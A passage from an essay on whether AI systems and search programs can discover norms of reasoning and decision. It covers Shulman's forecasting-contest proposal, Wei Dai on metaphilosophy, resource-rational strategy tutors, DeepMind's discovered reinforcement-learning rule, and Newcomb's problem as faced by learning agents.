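Extending this method to questions that nobody can check is much harder to defend. The forecaster changes its weights only after somebody calculates a loss, so if a constitution gives absurd answers about ethics and nobody can score them, its weight stays the same.

Goodman's puzzle also arises here, in a worse form. An AI that prefers the simplest theory that fits the evidence on every subject would get the same score in the contest as one that does so only for checkable questions and follows its intuitions about everything else. We could at least settle the emerald case by waiting until 2031, but waiting would not help here, because the two AIs differ only on questions that nobody will ever be able to check.

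The two constitutions differ on whether to prefer simple rules on uncheckable questions, so preferring the first AI because its rule is simpler would assume an answer to the question in dispute. Simplicity plays a similar role in Schechter's view that selection gave us fully general rules of deduction because they were easier to store.

Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that success on checkable questions may come mostly from finding economical theories that fit the data, whereas ethics may also depend on having the right starting points. He replies that if we cannot trust accurate, superintelligent reasoners with philosophy, it is hard to see what could assure us of the right answers. That may be true, but it only gives us reason to think the plan is the best available, and does not support believing what the winners say.

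He also suggests that training might improve the AIs' intuitions, because a superintelligence would presumably lack common human biases, such as failing to care about the scale of a problem that one cannot picture. But thinking that saving 200,000 birds is hardly better than saving 2,000 is a mistake only if the number of birds matters. Most people would say that it does, though they would not have learned this from a forecasting contest.

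Human examples are not very reassuring either. Isaac Newton had perhaps the best record in history on checkable questions about motion and light, but he also spent years on alchemy and on working out dates from biblical prophecy. A defender of Shulman's plan could say that Newton used different methods for those subjects, and that the plan is to trust methods rather than people. But the judges would still have to make sure that an AI working on ethics was using the same method that had succeeded on checkable questions.

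At least one rule also seems right for checkable claims and wrong for others. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, argues that it is correct to ignore who is speaking when we can inspect a claim directly. A proof is valid whoever wrote it. But most claims that AI systems deal with are testimony, and the source of testimony can be evidence. If a tobacco executive admits that smoking is harmful, the admission may deserve extra weight because it goes against his interests. An AI that had learned from mathematics to ignore sources would miss this evidence.

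Current models seem to have no settled rule for how an argument's source should affect their rating of its strength. Loi asked several models to rate the same arguments, changing only the organisation each argument was attributed to. GPT-6 Sol gave an argument about national security an average of 0.359 out of 1 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.639 when it was attributed to College Republicans. For an argument about civil rights, the two averages were 0.742 and 0.721. In an earlier, less controlled exercise, Claude Sonnet 4 lowered its rating of one argument because the position was unexpected from the politician who made it, but raised its rating of another for much the same reason.

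A contest could probably teach an AI when to consider the source, because people can often check testimony later. For instance, developers could score the AIs on how well they judge predictions that think tanks made ten years ago. Testimony is therefore a problem only for some contests, such as one made up of mathematics. The example still shows that a rule with a perfect record on one kind of question can be a bad rule for another.

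Loi does not think designers can write down the correct rules for testimony in advance. He proposes instead to test a policy for forming beliefs by asking whether people who want to keep up a cooperative, self-correcting inquiry could reasonably reject it. For example, people whom an overconfident AI would mislead could reasonably reject a policy of overclaiming. This test needs no score, so it could apply where Shulman's contest cannot. But it yields norms only for people who want such an inquiry. Someone also has to judge which rejections are reasonable, and two constitutions could easily differ on that.

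Developers could at least test how well success carries over from one subject to another. If the constitutions that did best in chemistry also did best in forecasting elections and in guessing which mathematical conjectures were true, that would be some evidence for a general skill. Developers could also test AIs on questions that were once philosophical but can now be checked. For example, they could ask an AI trained on nothing written after 1800 whether matter consists of atoms, which people had argued about for more than 2,000 years without being able to check. However, such questions are a biased sample because they all became checkable. Those that remain in philosophy may have remained there because they are different.

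Agreement among AIs is another possible sign of success. In an interview with Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog (Matthew Adelstein) discussed training AIs with different constitutions and looking for convergence among them. He has also suggested mixing the views of the best ones, so that the peculiarities of any single constitution do less damage. Agreement is good evidence when the AIs reach their views independently. AIs that learned from the same books, and that developers selected with the same contest, might agree because they share a mistake.

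### Wei Dai on what we don't understand about philosophy

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, has argued for years that this problem deserves more attention. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he describes how he came to metaphilosophy, the attempt to explain how philosophy works. At about 20 he thought that Bayesian probability, with a universal prior like Solomonoff's, was an elegant solution to the philosophy of science. Puzzles about probability led him to decision theory, which he also found very hard to complete. He then asked where decision theory comes from, and answered that it seems to come from philosophers doing philosophy, which nobody can explain very well.

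Dai objects to plans like Shulman's on the grounds that we understand scientific progress much better than philosophical progress. The methods of the two fields look different, at least on the surface, so he finds it suspicious that the same AI techniques should work equally well for both. A commenter on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) adds that Solomonoff induction gives an imperfect formal account of science, and logic and set theory give one of mathematics, but philosophy has nothing remotely like them. The commenter thinks that our better understanding of science and mathematics also explains why people make faster progress in them and why it is easier to improve AIs at them.

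If that is right, AIs could become very good at science while remaining mediocre philosophers. Bentham's Bulldog ranks present models above most undergraduates in philosophy but below doctoral students. In June 2026, Forethought published Fin Moorhouse's interview with Dai. They discussed whether the wisdom of the most advanced AIs must lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science, and whether we need to solve metaphilosophy before trusting AIs with crucial decisions about the long-run future. Elsewhere Dai has argued for pausing AI development now, partly to gain time for work on metaphilosophy.

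The philosopher Timothy Williamson would reject the contrast that Dai starts from. He considers philosophy a science, though like mathematics not a natural one, and thinks it differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another. He also thinks it advances through small contributions from thousands of people rather than mainly through the visions of a few geniuses. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* concludes from this view that AIs able to automate the other sciences could automate philosophy too, with many copies working on small problems at the same time. The essay still judges Dai more likely to be right.

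Mathematics is the best comparison for Williamson's side, since mathematicians also make progress without experiments. But mathematicians can check a proof line by line, so a thousand copies of an AI can divide up the work and throw away whatever fails. A thousand copies working on the theory of knowledge would produce many arguments, and it is much less clear how they would decide which to throw away. Another commenter on the essay says that people get stuck in wrong answers unusually easily in philosophy, because contradictions are harder to spot than in mathematics and observation often doesn't expose the mistake.

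*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), also by Dai, considers the possibility that philosophy is a completely general but very slow way of solving problems. People can spend their whole lives on a question without becoming very confident in an answer. If slowness is the main problem, AIs could help a great deal, and Bentham's Bulldog expects philosophy to speed up more than most subjects because it seldom has to wait for an experiment. He adds that very capable AIs could invent better methods of doing philosophy than anyone has thought of so far, though he admits that inventing such a method might require the same ability the method was meant to provide.

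A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* also objected to Dai that people are terrible at long chains of abstract reasoning without feedback, so anyone who wants to make progress in philosophy should do difficult things in the world, such as building a company. When Dai asked which philosophical questions that would clarify, the commenter answered that it had helped him with everything from practical decisions to his own values. That is plausible, but such experience seems unlikely to settle what makes a prior reasonable.

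His other objection was that there might be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences. Dai replied that this is definitely possible and that he wished more people would study it. If so, a contest could not discover the right constitution for philosophical questions, because none would exist. Another commenter thought this would make the work more urgent, since people would then have to decide which approaches they endorse before handing the questions to something smarter than themselves.

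Dai reports that few people are working on any of this. One person he knows thinks making AIs philosophically competent won't be very hard and has a specific idea for how to do it, but has been too busy to publish it.

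## Programs that search for good decision strategies

Programs can search for the best strategy for simple decisions, such as choosing a hotel, where each choice can be scored by its price. Philosophers have no such agreed way to score answers in philosophy. The strategies that programs find include how much to find out before choosing, and they read like advice on how to think.

### Counting the cost of thinking

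According to decision theory, people should choose the option with the highest expected value, but working out expected values takes time. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz 2013, first presented in 1987) points out that the standard axioms don't specify which calculations to do when there isn't time for all of them. A doctor in an emergency may do better with a rough estimate now than with an exact one in an hour. The paper therefore proposes valuing a calculation by the benefit of its result minus the loss from the time it takes.

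In 2020, the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed a general theory of this kind, called resource rationality. *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2020) defines a strategy's resource rationality as the expected value of its results minus the expected cost of the time and mental effort it uses. A person's best strategy is the one with the highest average score among those they can carry out. Two people who want the same things can therefore have different best strategies if one of them thinks more slowly.

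Suppose you can keep the contents of one of two boxes, each of which holds either 10 or 0 with equal chance. You may look inside the boxes before choosing, but each look subtracts c from your payoff. A program can find the best strategy by treating each look as an action, listing every possible state of your knowledge, and working backwards from the final choice.

| What you know | Value of choosing now | Value of looking in an unopened box first |
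|---|---|---|
| One box holds 10 | 10 | 10 − c |
| One box holds 0 | 5 | 5 − c |
| Nothing | 5 | 7.5 − c |

The first two rows show that a second look is never worth paying for. If the first box holds 10, you should take it. If it holds 0, you should take the other box whatever is in it. The value of a first look is therefore the average of 10 and 5, minus c. If a look costs 1, you should look once, because 6.5 is more than 5. If it costs 3, you should choose blind, because 4.5 is less than 5. The two options are equally good at a cost of 2.5.

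If there are more boxes of the same kind and each look costs less than 2.5, the best strategy is to keep looking until you find a 10 or only one box is left unopened. Nobody has to give the program this rule, because it follows from the payoffs and the cost.

### Teaching people what the program found

Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies*, tested whether people could learn strategies found in this way. In their game, a player moves a spider three steps from the centre of a web to its edge. Each location the spider visits adds or subtracts up to $4 at the first step, up to $8 at the second, and either $24 or $48 at the third. The amounts are hidden at first, but before moving, the player can pay $1 to click on any location and reveal its amount. The clicks stand in for steps of thought, so the researchers could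 see how people planned.

The program found that players should look at the final locations first. If one of them is worth $48, they should go there without checking what lies on the way, because a path ending in $48 pays at least $36 in total and no path with a worse ending can pay more than that.

Callaway and colleagues built a tutor to teach the strategy by comparing the value of each click with that of the best one available. In the box problem with a cost of 1, for example, choosing without looking would count as a loss of 1.5. After a bad click, the player had to wait while the tutor highlighted better places to look, and larger losses meant longer waits. Players who moved without any planning waited 42 seconds. A second group were told only whether their first move was right, and had to wait if it was wrong. A third group practised without feedback. After ten rounds of training, everyone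 played without help.

In the results below, 0 is the expected score for choosing a path at random and 100 is the score of the best strategy, or an approximation to it.

| Test | People recruited | Tutor | Feedback on moves | Practice alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same game | 151 | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Five-step flight planning | 297 | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Flight planning a day later | 297 | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
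| Game with equal ranges at every step | 179 | 77.2 | 63.0 | 59.0 |
| Planning a cheap road trip | 1,380 | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

In the first experiment, people who had worked with the tutor began by checking a final location in 98% of rounds, compared with 66% for those who had practised alone. Many people therefore find the strategy by themselves, but a good number do not, even when they know the payoffs and the price of a click. *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies* (He and Lieder, 2024) argues that people discover such strategies by a kind of trial and error applied to their own thinking. Models of this process, fitted to people's behaviour, discovered new strategies more slowly than the people had.

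The road trip is the most realistic test, and its results are the weakest. Players had to reach a city with an airport and could look up hotel prices along the way. Prices varied most in the airport cities, so it was still worth checking the end of the trip first. People trained by the tutor did so in only 46% of rounds. They did better than people who had practised alone, but their lead over those who had received feedback on their moves could easily have been due to chance. Callaway and colleagues also list only 963 people across the experiment's four groups. The fourth group watched a video about planning instead of practising.

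Two further experiments suggest that the pupils had learned a habit without much understanding. In one, with 417 people, the full tutor raised scores from 76 to 88, but showing people the better click without making them wait had no clear effect. In the other, people kept using the tutor's strategy in a new environment where it had no particular advantage. Callaway and colleagues think that before anyone uses such tutors in real life, researchers need to find a way to teach people to recognise when a strategy applies.

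Skirzyński and colleagues tried to state the advice in words. They used a similar game, in which a monkey climbs a tree, and recorded the best strategy's clicks. A second program then searched for a short logical rule that would produce most of the same clicks. It built the rules from 14,206 descriptions the researchers had generated, such as whether a location is on the highest unexplored level. The researchers translated the rules into flowcharts by hand. In one flowchart, players check the top level until they find a 48 and then stop. Following it earns an average of 39.17 points a round, compared with 39.97 for the best strategy.

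When the largest rewards came last, people with the flowchart had a median score of 36.80, compared with 33.25 for people without it (157 people). When all the steps had the same range of rewards, the medians were 6.20 and 4.00 (119 people). When the largest rewards came first, the difference between 24.45 and 22.85 was not statistically significant (146 people), probably because most people look at nearby rewards anyway. Because it is simplified, the flowchart for equal ranges earns 7.03 points a round, about a quarter less than the full strategy's 9.33.

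These experiments show that people can follow the flowcharts and usually make better decisions when they do. The experiments are not good evidence that anyone was persuaded, because Skirzyński and colleagues told the participants with flowcharts to follow them and paid them for doing so, but paid the other participants for their scores. In a fourth experiment, flowcharts improved decisions more than performance feedback did.

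All of these games are small. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) extends the search to larger problems by splitting them into a hierarchy of smaller ones. *An intelligent tutor for planning in large partially observable environments* (2023) tested people on tasks where they could not observe everything. Those who trained with a tutor did better than those who practised alone, but the environments were still highly simplified.

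### A learning rule that nobody wrote

The spider program searched for a strategy for one game. Researchers at Google DeepMind went further and searched for a rule for learning how to play many games. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions, receives rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to get more of them. The rule for making these adjustments normally comes from human experts, who develop it through theory and a lot of experiments. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published a method in *Nature* for finding the rule automatically:

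1. Start with a large population of agents, each in its own environment, and a single neural network with random settings.
2. Let the network read each agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and set targets for the agent's behaviour and predictions. The agent adjusts itself to come closer to the targets.
3. Measure how well the agents perform, and calculate what small change to the network would have made them perform better.
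4. Make that change and repeat.

The network starts out as a useless rule for learning and gradually becomes a good one. Some of its predictions have no assigned meaning, so training can give them whatever meaning is useful. Oh and colleagues found that these predictions came to carry information about large upcoming rewards and about how varied the agent's future choices would be.

Oh and colleagues discovered one version of the rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. It also worked on ProcGen and DMLab-30, two sets of environments it had not learned from. They then added those environments to the training to produce Disco103, and tested both versions on three more games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that the discovered rules beat or were competitive with the best existing ones on several benchmarks, and improved as the training environments became more numerous and varied.

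The first follow-ups were less favorable to Disco103. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) compared it with DQN, a rule that DeepMind researchers designed by hand and published in 2015. He trained five agents per game with each rule, for 4 million steps. Disco103 did better on the Atari games Qbert (874 points to 409) and Seaquest (441 to 389) but worse on the other four games. On Breakout it scored 1.6, hardly more than the 1.4 of an untrained rule, while DQN scored 9.2. The test may be somewhat unfair to Disco103, because Gaspard's agents were small, read the console's memory instead of the screen, and were trained for much less time than those of Oh and colleagues. Still, the results suggest that the discovered rule is not uniformly better than the old ones.

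Gaspard also tried to discover a rule of his own using 16 games with randomly generated dynamics and rewards. Agents that learned by this rule did better than agents with an untrained rule on all 26 games he tested, but worse than DQN agents on most of them. He had far less computing power than Oh and colleagues, so nobody knows how good such a rule could become.

Disco103 came from environments with only one learner. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) tested it with partners that were also learning. In the cooking game Overcooked, agents trained with a standard human-designed method scored 18.5 with their usual partners but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones, while agents trained with Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. In a short navigation task, however, a team's score rose by 1.07 even though the agent using Disco103 had become slightly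 worse at working with the initial version of its partner. Luo and Li call their findings laws, which is a strong claim to base on a handful of simulated tasks.

People can't use Disco103 as advice, because it exists as the settings of a neural network and nobody has translated them into steps a person could follow. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) takes a newer approach, using language models to rewrite the source code of working reinforcement learning programs. People can read the resulting code, but the models may be drawing on what people have already written about the subject.

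### Who chose the payoff and the cost

People chose the measure of success for each of these programs. In the box problem, someone decided that 10 is better than 0 and that each look subtracts 1 or 3. Horvitz asked doctors how they would trade speed against accuracy, and Oh and colleagues used the rewards built into the games. The programs then found hypothetical norms, of the same kind as Simon's norms for finding laws quickly.

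Programs could take over some of this work. Callaway and colleagues acknowledge that a fee per click only roughly represents the cost of planning, and suggest measuring people's time and mental effort instead. But measuring effort does not show that it is a cost. People who do crosswords want to think, and someone who enjoyed looking into the boxes should look into both.

The same doubt applies to the payoff. Suppose a look costs 1, and you will lose your house unless you end the night with at least 10. You should choose without looking, which gives you a 50% chance of keeping the house, because paying for a look would leave you with at most 9. A program that counts only money would give you the wrong advice, and playing more rounds would not reveal the mistake.

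People also told the program to maximise an average. Looking once at a cost of 1 gives you a 75% chance of 9 and a 25% chance of −1, while choosing without looking never leaves you with less than 0. Someone who cares most about the worst case would therefore not look. Telling the program to maximise the average assumes that this person is wrong, or at least that the advice is meant for other people. In Newcomb's problem, people disagree even about how to calculate the average.

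These discoveries are about the means to a given goal, but they are not trivial. People had known the norm of maximising expected value for centuries without knowing what it implied for a player who moves a spider and pays a dollar per click. Callaway and colleagues note that attempts to teach people logic, probability and expected utility have had limited success, partly because trying to calculate the value of every possible action is a poor strategy for anyone short of time.

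### Are all norms of belief like this?

Epistemic instrumentalists think we ought to follow norms of belief because doing so helps us achieve our goals, as Hannon and Woodard explain in *The Construction of Epistemic Normativity*. If instrumentalists are right, all norms of belief are hypothetical, meaning that they depend on our goals, so it is not a flaw in a machine that it finds only hypothetical ones.

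In 2003 the philosopher Thomas Kelly raised the best-known objection to instrumentalism, which is that what we have reason to believe does not seem to depend on our goals in the way instrumentalism implies. Hannon and Woodard adapt one of his examples. Max has missed the last episode of his favourite series and badly wants to avoid hearing how it ends, but a colleague shouts that Lucia dies. Max now has excellent evidence that Lucia dies, and he ought to believe it, although believing it serves none of his goals. In a second example, Alexei finds strong evidence that his wife is having an affair. He knows that believing it would end his marriage, so he convinces himself that she is faithful. This may be good for him, but he is not believing as he should.

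Kelly could accept everything the spider program found. Resource rationality is a theory of which information to seek, so it can explain why Max had a good reason to stay away from his colleagues that morning. What to believe once the information arrives is a separate question, which the program did not address because its designers had already specified how each click changes what the player believes. In the box problem, for example, if you look and see 0, you are assumed to believe the box holds 0.

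A program could also search for rules of belief. If it scored them by Alexei's happiness, it might well recommend that he ignore the evidence. Most people would say that the program had found a way to save a marriage but not the correct norm of belief. Its designers could score accuracy instead, but then they would be relying on the norm that Kelly says binds us anyway.

Some instrumentalists reply that every true belief has a little value in itself, but it is hard to see what is valuable about knowing the number of blades of grass in Central Park. Hilary Kornblith replies that we need true beliefs to get whatever we want. This is a good reason to care about truth in general, but it does not explain what is wrong with believing, on no evidence, that there are 1,765,920 blades of grass in the park if nothing you want depends on it.

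Other instrumentalists argue that we ought to follow the evidence as a policy, even when doing so doesn't serve our goals, because it serves them in the long run. Hannon and Woodard compare this to following a map that you have good reason to think is wrong about the road ahead, just because it is usually right. An instrumentalist could also accept that Alexei has no reason to believe the truth. But we would still criticise a mother who believed, against plain evidence, that her son was innocent of a crime, however much she had to gain from believing it.

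Hannon and Woodard argue that norms of belief serve the goals of a community. When everyone follows the same norms, people can trust what others tell them. A variant of the box problem shows how this might work. Suppose a look costs 3, and 100 people each have to choose between the same two boxes and will each receive the full contents of the one they choose. Nobody who cares only about their own winnings should pay to look. But if one person looks and reports honestly, each person's expected winnings rise from 5 to 7.5, a total gain of 250 for a cost of 3. A program that added up everyone's winnings would find the norm "look, and tell the truth about what you see", even though looking costs the person who does it more than they gain.

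This explains why other people criticise Alexei, since a community full of people like him would be a poor source of information. It is less clear that it answers Kelly's objection. If Alexei never mentions his wife to anyone, his belief misleads nobody, and the problem with the map returns. Hannon and Woodard could reply that the benefits depend on people not making exceptions for themselves. They also doubt that norms should be understood in terms of reasons, so they need not show that Alexei has a reason of his own to face the evidence. But Kelly would probably say that they had not addressed his objection, which was about what Alexei has reason to believe.

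## Newcomb's problem

The program that mastered the spider game could rank strategies because nobody disputes how to calculate the average value of a click. In Newcomb's problem, people agree about the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy but still disagree about which choice has the higher expected value. Newcomb's problem is therefore the hardest case for discovering norms of decision by looking at results.

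The problem is named after the physicist William Newcomb, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. A transparent box containing $1,000 sits next to an opaque box. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already examined you. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. Her predictions are correct for 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers. You know all this, you care only about the money, and you will never play again.

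### Two ways to value a choice

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news about the results. If you learned that you were going to one-box, you would be 99% sure that the opaque box was full. If you learned that you were going to two-box, you would be 99% sure that it was empty. The values are therefore:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
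- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act you expect to cause the best results. The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and nothing you do now can change that. If q is your confidence that the box is full, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever q is. A friend who could see into the box would tell you to take both boxes, whether she saw a million dollars or nothing.

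The wording of the problem can make either answer look more natural. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) presents a version in which you get the box with the uncertain contents no matter what and decide only whether to take $1,000 as well, which makes leaving the money behind seem odd.

EDT can favour one-boxing even if the predictor is less accurate than this. If the predictor is right with probability R, EDT values one-boxing at $1,000,000 × R and two-boxing at $1,000,000 × (1 − R) + $1,000, so it favours one-boxing whenever R is above 0.5005. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, uses this to answer philosophers who dismiss the problem as science fiction. A predictor could beat 50.05% with ordinary statistics about people, such as their age or grades. Suppose people with poor grades in mathematics one-box slightly more often, and the predictor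 fills the box for them, but leaving the $1,000 behind will not change your grades. Neal thinks that once people picture the mechanism in this much detail, they will see that they should take both boxes.

He gives a different answer for a predictor who is almost never wrong. He argues that she could achieve this only by simulating people's thoughts, and that a simulation of you might be conscious and unable to tell that it was not you. If you think you are equally likely to be the simulation and the real person, there is an even chance that one-boxing will cause the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box, and an even chance that it will cost you $1,000. On average, one-boxing is worth $499,500 more, so CDT recommends it too. (This assumes that the simulation cares how much the real person wins.)

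Neal concludes that CDT gives the right answer in every version. Supporters of EDT can agree with him about the simulation and still reject his verdict on the statistical predictor, where he relies on intuition. He counts 57 years of debate without a consensus.

### Who ends up rich

The best-known argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up rich. Suppose 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers play, and the predictor is right about exactly 99% of each group.

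| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $0 | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 10 people get $1,001,000 | 990 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

If the point of deciding well is to get what you want, the one-boxers seem to be doing it better.

Causal decision theorists reply that the one-boxers were offered better options. Nearly all the one-boxers took $1,000,000 when they could have had $1,001,000, while nearly all the two-boxers took $1,000 when they could have had nothing. An heir who throws away $1,000 is still richer than a careful clerk, but that is no reason for the clerk to throw money away.

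One-boxers can answer that the heir's wealth has nothing to do with his carelessness, whereas the people who took one box found it full because they were going to leave the $1,000 behind. Causal decision theorists accept this and say it is a good reason to want to be a one-boxer before the predictor examines you, but that she has already acted by the time you choose.

One side compares the averages in the last column, and the other compares the two rows within each of the middle columns. A machine that watched a million people play could fill in the table more precisely, but that would not help it decide which comparison to make. As *Realism and Rationality* points out, causal decision theorists already know that people who follow their advice tend to earn less in this situation.

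In a similar case, the comparison within columns looks more sensible. Imagine that smoking is harmless, but that a gene causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Smokers die younger on average, but smoking harms no one, with or without the gene, so anyone who enjoys it might as well smoke. A simple reading of EDT implies that you should abstain, because smoking would be evidence that you have the gene. Supporters of EDT usually deny that EDT implies this. They say that your craving is already evidence of whether you have the gene, and that giving in to it adds no more.

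### What a learning machine would find

Letting a machine play Newcomb's problem many times and keep its winnings would not be a neutral test of which choice is rational. What the machine learns depends on what the predictor can foresee and on how programmers designed the machine.

Suppose the predictor foresees each act with 99% accuracy. The machine keeps a running average of its winnings from each act and usually chooses the act with the higher average. The averages will approach $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so the machine will learn to one-box. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) tested standard learners on a version of Newcomb's problem, and they learned to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

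A causal decision theorist will say that this machine has learned a correlation. Its choices almost always match the predictions, so its averages don't show what it would have won by choosing differently with the contents of the box held fixed. The machine's game also differs slightly from a genuine Newcomb problem. Neal's conditions for a genuine problem rule out any concern with future rounds, and he thinks they probably require that nobody plays twice, but a machine that learns from averages has to play repeatedly.

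Now suppose the predictor knows only the machine's policy, meaning the probability p that it one-boxes. She might have read its source code but be unable to foresee the random numbers it uses to make each choice. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), consider this more realistic for AI. Suppose also that the predictor fills the box with probability p.

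| Probability of one-boxing | Average for one-boxing | Average for two-boxing | Average for the whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $901,000 | $900,100 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $101,000 | $100,900 |
| 0% | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in every row, so a machine that values acts one at a time will tend to two-box more often once its estimates are accurate. This moves it down the table to rows where the boxes hold less money, but two-boxing still looks better there, and it ends up in the bottom row with $1,000 a round. A program that tries out whole policies would compare the figures in the last column and choose to one-box every time.

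Bell and colleagues proved a general result about machines that estimate the value of each act separately. Suppose such a machine eventually chooses the act that looks best nearly every time, its estimates become accurate, and it settles on a policy. That policy must then be ratifiable, meaning that every act it includes is the best available act for someone who has that policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing every time is ratifiable. A machine that had settled on one-boxing would still try two-boxing occasionally, find that it paid $1,001,000, and change its policy.

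A machine that stopped experimenting early enough could remain a one-boxer, because it would never find out what two-boxing paid. Experimenting usually keeps a learner from getting stuck in a bad habit, but here it can cost the learner nearly a million dollars a round.

Some of these machines never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, you can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has already gone to the city where he predicts you will be. If he knows only your policy, the best policy is to choose each city with equal probability, and this is also the only ratifiable one. But a machine that nearly always chooses whatever looks best can't mix its choices evenly, so it can't settle on this policy.

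Bell and colleagues also tested machines whose choices vary more smoothly with their estimates. In a variant where it is best to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, these machines reliably learned to do so if they reduced the randomness of their choices slowly enough. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss is ten times as bad as a win is good, and the opponent chooses each move with the same probability as the machine, the machines never seemed to settle. Bell and colleagues suspect they can't, but have not proved it.

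The same pattern can arise outside thought experiments. Bell and colleagues imagine a company that randomly sets its self-driving car to drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both, and careful driving will probably perform better. But if the company sells thousands of careful cars, other drivers will learn that it is safe to cut in front of them. The experiment correctly compared two ways of driving on a given day, but it didn't test what happens when a whole fleet drives the same way.

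Each side can fit these results into its own view. Philosophers who think a rational decision has to be ratifiable can say that the machine that learned to two-box got it right. Bell and colleagues, who judge policies by total reward, regard its two-boxing as a failure that should be corrected. A causal decision theorist can even welcome the program that searches over whole policies and finds one-boxing. If the predictor examines the machine after it has adopted a policy, adopting a one-boxing policy causes the predictor to fill the box, and causal decision theory recommends doing what causes the best results.

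Sometimes the reward also depends on a person's judgement. Oesterheld (2019) studies an agent that tries to get the highest score from an overseer, who scores each act by how good she expects its results to be. The agent uses a decision theory to choose, and the overseer uses one to score. Suppose she scores each choice without opening the box. If she reasons evidentially, she will give one-boxing 990,000 points and two-boxing 11,000. If she reasons causally, she will always give two-boxing 1,000 points more than one-boxing. An agent that learns from her scores will therefore learn to choose whichever option her theory favours.

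### The right act and the best procedure

*Realism and Rationality* explains why tests like these do not settle the dispute. A theory of which act is right is different from a procedure that someone could follow or build into a machine. The philosopher William MacAskill calls the first a criterion of rightness and the second a decision procedure. Once we choose a measure of performance, we can ask how well a decision procedure performs, but that question does not apply to a criterion of rightness.

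For example, if you want to fall asleep, the right thing to do is whatever will get you to sleep, but someone who lies awake asking what that is will probably stay awake. Counting sheep might be a better procedure, but that doesn't show that the criterion is wrong.

Garfinkel says that causal decision theorists would apply the distinction to machines. If an AI system will face many Newcomb problems and cannot modify itself, they would not advise building it to always do what CDT recommends. They might well advise building a one-boxer, even though they think it will do the wrong thing each time it one-boxes.

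Garfinkel gives another example in which the best plan according to CDT includes a choice that violates CDT. Suppose the predictor is perfect, and before she examines you, you can have brain surgery that will make you one-box. CDT recommends the surgery, because it will cause her to fill the box. But when you one-box afterwards, CDT implies that you should have taken both boxes. If you refuse the surgery, CDT implies that you should have had it. Whatever you do, at least one of your choices is wrong by CDT's standards.

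Many people think this counts against CDT. It does seem strange for a theory of rational choice to recommend becoming someone who will choose irrationally. But people sometimes have good reason to make themselves less rational. For example, someone who knows that he will be robbed tomorrow might do well to take a drug that makes him too confused to open the safe, even though his actions under the drug would still be irrational.

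A machine could certainly discover which procedures earn the most in a given set of problems. This would be a hypothetical norm for people who build machines and want them to earn money, and both sides could accept it. Garfinkel thinks they already agree about how much each kind of agent will earn. They disagree about what you ought to do when the boxes are in front of you. Garfinkel gives less than a 10% chance that finding the correct decision theory would help prevent large-scale accidents with AI, because knowing which act is right would not tell anyone how a given machine will behave.

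Even the claim that one procedure performs better than another depends on what you hold fixed when you compare them. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting scores more whatever the other player does, so if you change one player's program while the other player goes on cooperating, a program that defects does better than one that cooperates, with 5 points against 3. But if both players must run the same program, one that cooperates does better, with 3 points against 1.

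### Functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT) as an alternative to both older theories. It treats a decision as the output of a function that may also be running somewhere else. Two calculators of the same model will give the same answer to 7 × 8, even though neither affects the other. Similarly, if the predictor works out what you will do by running something like your own decision process, her prediction and your choice are outputs of the same function. Under FDT, you should choose the output that leads to the best results, given that it will be the output everywhere the function runs. In Newcomb's problem, that means taking one box.

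FDT recommends smoking in the example of the gene, because the gene does not run your decision procedure. It differs from both EDT and CDT in an example from Derek Parfit. You are dying in the desert, and a driver who is good at reading people will take you to town only if he predicts that you will pay him once you get there. If you care only about yourself, EDT and CDT do not recommend paying, because once you are safe in town, paying neither causes you any benefit nor gives you evidence of one. The driver foresees this and leaves you behind. FDT recommends paying, so the driver takes people who follow it to town.

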